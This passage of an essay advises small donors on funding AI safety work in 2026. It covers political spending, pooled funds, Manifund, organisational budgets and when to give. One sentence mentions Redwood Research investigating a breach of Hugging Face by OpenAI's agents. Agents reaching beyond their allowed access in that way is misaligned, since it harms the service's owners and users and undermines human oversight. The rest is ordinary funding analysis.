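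Rich donors can still spend as much as they like through super PACs, political committees that must operate separately from the candidates they support. Leading the Future, a super PAC opposed to strict AI regulation, started with more than $100 million. Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October 2026 the super PAC had gone a whole quarter without reporting a new donation, and that pro-safety committees had become a major source of money. Curi (2026) had reported the surge in pro-safety money two days earlier, in *AI safety money floods into political races*. Election spending as a whole therefore looks much less neglected than it did when Levin wrote. A direct gift can still matter if the candidate has a serious record on AI, a close race and too little money for staff.

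### Projects that other funders refused

When several professional grantmakers have turned a project down, the most likely explanation may be that it isn't very good. Imagine 100 proposals, of which 20 deserve money. Three funders independently approve 70% of the good proposals and 10% of the bad ones. About 59 proposals will get no approvals, and on average only about 0.5 of those will be good. A small donor who picks at random from the rejected proposals has less than a 1% chance of finding a good one, compared with 20% from the original 100.

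If instead all 100 proposals are for lobbying and none of the three funders pays for lobbying, all 100 are left over, and 20 are still good. Real cases fall somewhere between the two, because funders share tastes, talk to each other and sometimes run out of time. It helps to ask the applicant which funders read the proposal and what reasons they gave. "They don't fund our kind of work" is a better answer than "they never explained", although an applicant may not know the real reason.

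AI Safety Camp, a training programme for new researchers, shows how hard this can be to judge from outside. In the discussion of *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, one commenter saw a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason not to support the camp in its current form, and asked whether anybody had written down the case against it. A 2022 participant wrote that MATS, a better-funded programme, could not have replaced the camp for them. Both comments are reasonable, but the second is evidence only that the camp helped one person, and the funders would have wanted to know how many others it helped and at what cost.

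The same difficulty arises with the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that closed in 2025. According to a sympathetic account, it closed both because of its own hiring mistakes and because funders set the bar for advocacy too high. If both explanations are right, a small donor who knew only about the funders' high bar would have overrated the group.

### Whether people are scarcer than money

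Another objection is that money is no longer the main constraint on AI safety, at least in research. FAR.AI, a research group founded in 2022, secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. At that pace, good researchers are probably harder to find than the money to pay them, so another $1,000 would change very little. In early 2025, Todd had named FAR.AI among the technical non-profits that Open Philanthropy was probably underfunding, so this gap closed in about a year.

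Jacobin argues that AI safety as a whole is well funded. It reports that nearly $490 million of Coefficient's roughly $840 million in grants for 2025 went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, against about $150 million for global health and development. It also cites Anthropic's valuation as proof that hardly any problem has ever been less neglected. The grant figures are good evidence that established research groups have money, but the valuation is not. It reflects what investors expect Anthropic to earn from selling AI, and little of that will go to the groups that small donors support.

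Grantmakers are scarce too. Perhaps 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. When Coefficient tripled its technical safety team, the team's grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and its staff judged that the money did about as much good per dollar as before. So in 2024 there were plenty of good projects but too few people to evaluate them. In the formula, the large funder's last dollar can be worth a lot if a grantmaker has time to place it, but very little if it sits unspent.

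Small donors can supply some of that missing attention, but only if they already know the work. Someone who spends ten hours choosing where to give $500 allocates $50 per hour, while Coefficient's 70 or so AI safety staff each allocate roughly $3,000 per hour. A donor who works in the field may have seen a project up close and not need the ten hours. Someone starting from nothing would usually do better to rely on somebody else's judgement, or to spend the ten hours earning more to give.

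The shortage of people also seems less severe in advocacy. A British lobbyist with five or six years' experience and good government contacts wrote in 2026 that they had seen only one or two suitable AI safety jobs in the previous six to twelve months. This is a single case, but it is what we would expect if groups had people to hire but no money to pay them.

### Money without ties to AI companies

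Independence was on Levin's list in 2024, and the Anthropic listing has made it more important. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published in the online magazine AI Frontiers, that effective altruism has become too entangled with the AI industry and too willing to let AI take over from people, and that humanists should lead instead. The entanglement is partly financial. Effective altruists decided that AI was a top priority, and some went to work at AI companies, where their shares made them rich. They are now preparing to give to non-profits, including some that test, criticise or help regulate those companies.

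A director who hopes for a grant from Anthropic shareholders next year may decide not to publish a harsh assessment of Anthropic this year, even if nobody asks for a favourable report. This conflict of interest is sharpest over regulation. *I was Zohran’s campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026), written by an adviser to the campaign group Guardrails Alliance, argues that any law that meaningfully reduced the risk of extinction would also reduce the companies' profits, so campaigners should not expect OpenAI or Anthropic to be an ally when strict limits are under consideration.

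These are reasons to expect bias, but some evidence points the other way. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes how Redwood Research, while funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient, investigated a breach by OpenAI's agents of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The day before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement attacking the company's risk-taking, which more than 1,000 people signed, according to the centre's own newsletter, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). However, Open Philanthropy was not funding the centre when Todd wrote in early 2025, so the centre's willingness to attack Anthropic may partly reflect where its money came from.

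A donor who wants to help a group stay independent should ask what share of its income comes from AI companies, their staff and their large shareholders, and whether it has ever publicly criticised a company that its funders own. The group's size also matters. A thousand people giving $500 each would raise $500,000, or only 1.4% of Redwood's grant. The same money would cover half the annual costs of a campaign group with a $1 million budget, and that group could then afford to lose a major funder over something it had published.

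## Choosing where and when to give

A donor who wants to help a campaign group survive losing a funder first has to find the right group, which can take more time than a $500 gift justifies. The donor can instead give to a pooled fund, whose managers choose the grants, or use a regranting platform such as Manifund. Donors there pick from public proposals or leave the choice to a regrantor, who has a budget of other people's money to grant. Within an hour, a donor can check who runs a pooled fund and what it has funded recently. Reading a Manifund proposal takes no longer, but judging it requires some knowledge of the field. Giving directly usually involves sending the organisation questions, so a few hours' work can be spread over a week or more.

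Conscientious donors can easily spend more time on research than their gift justifies. If a donor values an hour at $30, ten hours of research use $300 worth of time. To be worthwhile, that research has to make a $500 gift 60% better, but a $20,000 gift only 1.5% better. A hundred people with $500 each could pool their money and draw lots for who allocates the whole $50,000, so that only the winner does the research.

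### Pooled funds and the end of LTFF

For years LTFF was the obvious pooled fund for AI safety, and its 2023 appeal shows in unusual detail what small donors' money would have bought. EA Funds, which ran LTFF, first estimated a gap of $3.84 million over six months. At the end of August it revised the appeal and asked the public for about $2.7 million (EA Funds, 2023). LTFF wanted to spend $6.2 million in those six months and expected about $700,000 from individuals. Open Philanthropy had stopped promising it a fixed sum and instead offered $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. The match would turn the expected $700,000 into $2.1 million, leaving a shortfall of $4.1 million. Another $2 million from individuals would close it, because the first $1.05 million of that would bring in the remaining $2.1 million of the match.

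A 2:1 match from Open Philanthropy adds $2 to each dollar donated, but Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent that $2 on something else. In the displacement formula, f is −2, so the gift is worth 3s − 2L. If LTFF's grants and Open Philanthropy's last dollar do equal good, the gift is worth the same as it would be without a match. The match triples the gift's value only if Open Philanthropy's money would otherwise have done nothing. The same caution applies to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which promises some grantees matching money, for example at 2:1. Grantees opt in to matching because it gives them more weight in the fund's allocation process, so a match doesn't mean that the fund prefers them to its other grantees.

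The worst of LTFF's shortage lasted about two weeks. By 13 September the fund had raised $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match, and one of its managers wrote that it was no longer very short of money for those six months, though it could still use more. Donors had used up the match by 21 December, according to a later update from EA Funds. LTFF's page on Manifund still describes the offer, under a note that it has ended. Old appeals stay online and often rank well in searches, so it helps to check the date and any later updates before relying on one.

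*What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* illustrates what extra money would buy at the Long-Term Future Fund. It describes fictional grants blended from real applications, with roughly how much the fund would need to raise over six months to make each one.

| Raised in six months | Example of a grant added at that level |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | A year's stipend for a highly recommended computer science PhD to study new ways that advanced models fail ($55,000) |
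| $1 million | Four months' support for a physics PhD student moving into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5 million | A Spanish translation of a blog series ($15,000) |
| $7.5 million | A communications firm to train staff at organisations concerned with the long-term future ($58,000) |
| $10 million | Travel to present a paper that the fund's managers don't think matters much ($2,000) |

The managers scored applications from −5 to 5. At the time, a grant needed an average score of 2.9, which put the bar somewhere between the $1 million and $5 million rows. The fund already had enough money for the $55,000 researcher, so a donor who gave because of that grant would have been funding a different one. The fund's policy was not to save money from one year to the next, so the bar was lower in years when it received more donations.

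LTFF paid out $12 million in 2022, about four times its estimated total for 2025. Its June 2024 report covered grants only up to March 2024, and in the summer of 2026 it was in transition and applicants might face delays. A gift today goes to its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has new managers and hardly any track record. Donors should ask the managers what they have funded so far, how much money they hold, and what else they would fund with another $1 million.

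### Manifund and Lightcone Commons

Applicants on Manifund post a proposal with a budget, and anyone can read it, comment and give. Larger donors also fund regrantors, who can approve grants without a committee, so money can reach a project within days. Manifund made about $3 million of grants in the first half of 2026, about the same rate as in 2025, while the rest of the field has grown quickly. Its average grant is still small enough that $1,000 from one person is a noticeable share.

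Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, sometimes publishes lists of projects that are looking for small donors. One list from 2024 included a project by Arb, a research consultancy, to produce an overview of AI safety research. Arb had raised about $10,000 by the time an Open Philanthropy grantmaker saw the list and planned to recommend another $5,000. The grantmaker added that the project would have been eligible for Open Philanthropy's call for proposals. The early donors had found good work, but they may have paid for something that Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, would have covered if Arb had applied there. Before giving to a proposal on Manifund, it is worth asking in the comments where else the applicant has applied for funding.

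Manifund also hired Caroline Ellison for an administrative job, "against considerable uproar", according to Jacobin. Ellison ran Alameda Research, the trading firm that spent FTX customers' money, and later pleaded guilty to fraud and testified against Bankman-Fried. Some donors will object to the hire on principle, and groups that had to return FTX money have a particular reason to mind. Other donors may think someone who cooperated with prosecutors should be able to work again. The hire affects the safety of a gift mainly if the job involves control over donors' money, and donors can ask Manifund whether it does.

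Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in the summer of 2026, is designed for richer people. Each funder ranks projects, or evaluators they trust, and software divides the cost where funders' choices overlap. If one funder would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets and the second pays the remaining $50,000. The platform expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round and has since announced that it has settled those grants.

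It doesn't take small gifts. It invites people who give at least $100,000 a year and may well put $50,000 or more into a round, and it adds a 5% fee. Small donors' money may still reach it through LTFF and another pooled fund, the ARM Fund, which each planned to put about $2 million into the first round. Donors to a pooled fund may want to ask whether it spends money this way, since they may then be paying the extra fee and relying on different people's judgement.

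Lightcone recommends that a new funder spend about 10 hours choosing evaluators, or 50 hours choosing organisations directly. Professional evaluators rarely have that long for each application. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a Survival and Flourishing Fund round with more than 200 applications and an official allowance of 30 hours for each evaluator, or about nine minutes an application. Mowshowitz spent more than the allowed time and still felt short of it. A small donor who spends two hours on one group will know less about the field than an evaluator but may well have looked at that group more closely.

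### Testing one organisation

Before giving directly to an organisation, a donor needs to know how much it plans to spend, how long its money will last, who else is likely to fund it, and what it would do with another $10,000.

In its 2025 appeal, Forethought planned to spend $4.1 million in 2026 with about 13 staff, or $5.1 million with about 16. The extra $1 million comes to roughly $325,000 for each of the three extra posts, including a share of the added fellowships and events. At that rate, $10,000 would pay for about eleven days of one post, but only once Forethought had secured its baseline budget to June 2027. When the appeal came out, Forethought already had enough to cover the baseline until mid-December 2026, and both Longview and Coefficient were recommending it to donors. The baseline therefore looked fairly safe, and a small gift would probably have paid for expansion or replaced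 money that a richer donor would otherwise have given.

By December 2026 those answers are out of date. Forethought's best argument for giving soon was that it had strong applicants for posts it had advertised in October 2025 and might not be able to afford to hire them all. It must have made those hiring decisions long ago. The money it held then would run out this month if it had raised nothing since, but with two such backers it has very probably raised more. A donor who likes its work should find out how much it has raised and what it wants to add in 2027.

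Balsa Research, the policy group that Mowshowitz helps with fundraising, works on US shipping law instead of AI safety, but its December 2026 appeal is a good model. With $250,000 it can continue much as it is and hire an editor, and $650,000 would pay for all the growth it considers realistic in a year. A full-time analyst costs about $150,000 and a part-time editor about $40,000. A donor can see that $10,000 covers about a quarter of the part-time editor's cost, and that a gift made after Balsa has raised $650,000 would add much less.

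Donors can look up a group's other funders in Manifund's *Trace*, which collects public records of AI safety grants. It doesn't include private gifts, so a group with few entries may still have plenty of money. Asking the group about its reserves is usually more informative, if it answers.

Published reviews can save some of this work. Michael Dickens, who moved towards AI risk in 2024, writes up the groups considered for each year's donation. In 2025 Dickens thought Americans for Responsible Innovation was unlikely to run short of money. Someone at the group replied that its political committee still depended on small donors, because the law caps individual gifts. Palisade Research, which demonstrates the offensive capabilities of AI systems, was one of Dickens's favourites but didn't answer emails about its finances. Dickens planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, partly because its letter-writing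 campaigns seemed valuable and nobody else was running any.

These reviews are useful because they assess how good a group is separately from whether it needs money. The rankings depend much more on Dickens's own views than the funding information does. Dickens wants a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe, and admits to having no qualifications for judging policy groups. A donor who prefers technical research can use the same funding information and choose a different group.

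### Giving now or waiting

In a May 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, someone who works in AI safety communications and policy urged individual donors to give as much as they could before the new wealth arrived. The author argued that elections and legislative debates would go ahead in the meantime, and that new organisations need years to earn credibility. The author also expected new large funders to start by choosing from existing groups, so early donors would help decide which groups those were. This last argument is the most persuasive for a small donor, because a few thousand dollars can keep a two-person project going until a large funder notices it but would make little difference to an established laboratory.

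Some of the argument is now out of date. The midterm elections are over, and Anthropic has gone public sooner than the author expected. Its employees will be able to sell or give away most of their shares during 2027, so a donor who gives today may be only months ahead of them. That is enough time to pay for an experiment or keep a campaign going, but not for a new organisation to build a reputation. At least one large funding round this year still had more good projects than it could fund. Mowshowitz found much better opportunities in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round than in earlier ones, and would have been happy to recommend far more money than it had.

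Some people have given early on a scale that few could copy. The household of Jeff Kaufman, a long-standing donor in the effective altruism movement, gave away 81% of its income in 2025. Anyone considering this should first have enough savings to live on through a period of unemployment. US donors can also generally deduct cash gifts to public charities only up to 60% of their income in one year, and have to carry the rest forward to later years.

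One reason to wait is that donors will know more later. In a year, the Transformative AI Fund should have some grants to show, and it will be clearer what Anthropic's shareholders choose to support. But if the shareholders' money fills the best gaps, donors who wait will have less to fund, so waiting works best if that money never comes.

That could happen if AI companies lost most of their value. Stan pointed out in September that the expected wave of giving depended on two companies' stock market listings, so a single slump could shrink most of it. Chen asked about five people how a crash would affect AI safety funders, and not all of their answers favour saving money in case it happens. One person thought funding might be worth much less after a crash, presumably because AI development would have slowed. Another said some Anthropic employees believed an AI slowdown would bring down the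 whole economy. If so, small donors might lose their jobs and savings just as large funders lost their fortunes.

Whether waiting makes sense depends on how likely a crash is and how much good a dollar would do after one. Suppose a dollar does 1 unit of good now, and in two years will do 0.5 units if the new money has arrived or 2 units if a crash has left good projects without funders. Waiting then does more good on average only if the chance of a crash is above one in three. If a dollar would do just 1 unit of good after a crash, waiting never does more good on average.

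A donor who wants to support both AI safety and global health over the next decade could give to AI safety first. Coefficient has promised large sums to GiveWell's recommendations up to 2028. After that, global health may need small donors more, while AI safety may have more money than it can use. This plan depends on both forecasts and on the donor continuing to give after the first few years. People who want the tax deduction this year but aren't ready to choose can use a donor-advised fund, an account that holds charitable money until the donor recommends a grant. They can't use that money for political groups, which limited Dickens, whose set-aside money was mostly in such an account.

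### Two donors

A teacher in Ohio has $500, an hour to spend and no contacts in AI safety, so the sensible choice within AI safety is a pooled fund. The teacher spends half an hour looking for the Transformative AI Fund's recent grants and the other half reading about two or three of them. If those grants seem to fund work that needed the money now, the teacher gives the $500 to the fund. If the fund has published no grants, the teacher gives to one of GiveWell's charities instead, because an hour isn't enough to find a good AI safety project from scratch. Since 2026, US taxpayers who take the standard deduction have been able to deduct up to $1,000 a year in cash gifts to charity. At a 22% tax rate, either gift costs the teacher $390.

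A software engineer with $20,000 to give and a week off emails six organisations on Monday, checks who else funds them while waiting for replies, and by Thursday has narrowed the choice to two. One is a 501(c)(3) training programme that could take one more researcher for $26,000. The other is a 501(c)(4) campaign group with ten weeks of reserves, which has found an organiser it can't yet afford to hire.

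The engineer pays tax at 24% and already itemises deductions, so giving $20,000 to the campaign group costs about as much after tax as giving $26,300 to the training programme. The campaign group therefore has to do about a third more good with each dollar to be the better choice. The engineer thinks it does, because two foundations turned it down only for being a lobbying group. The training programme's extra place is already being considered by a large funder, which will decide in January. On Friday the engineer calls the campaign group to ask whether anyone else has offered to pay the organiser. If nobody has, the engineer will give it the $20,000. If another donor has agreed to, the engineer will instead give $26,000 to the training programme, on condition that the large funder turns down the extra place.
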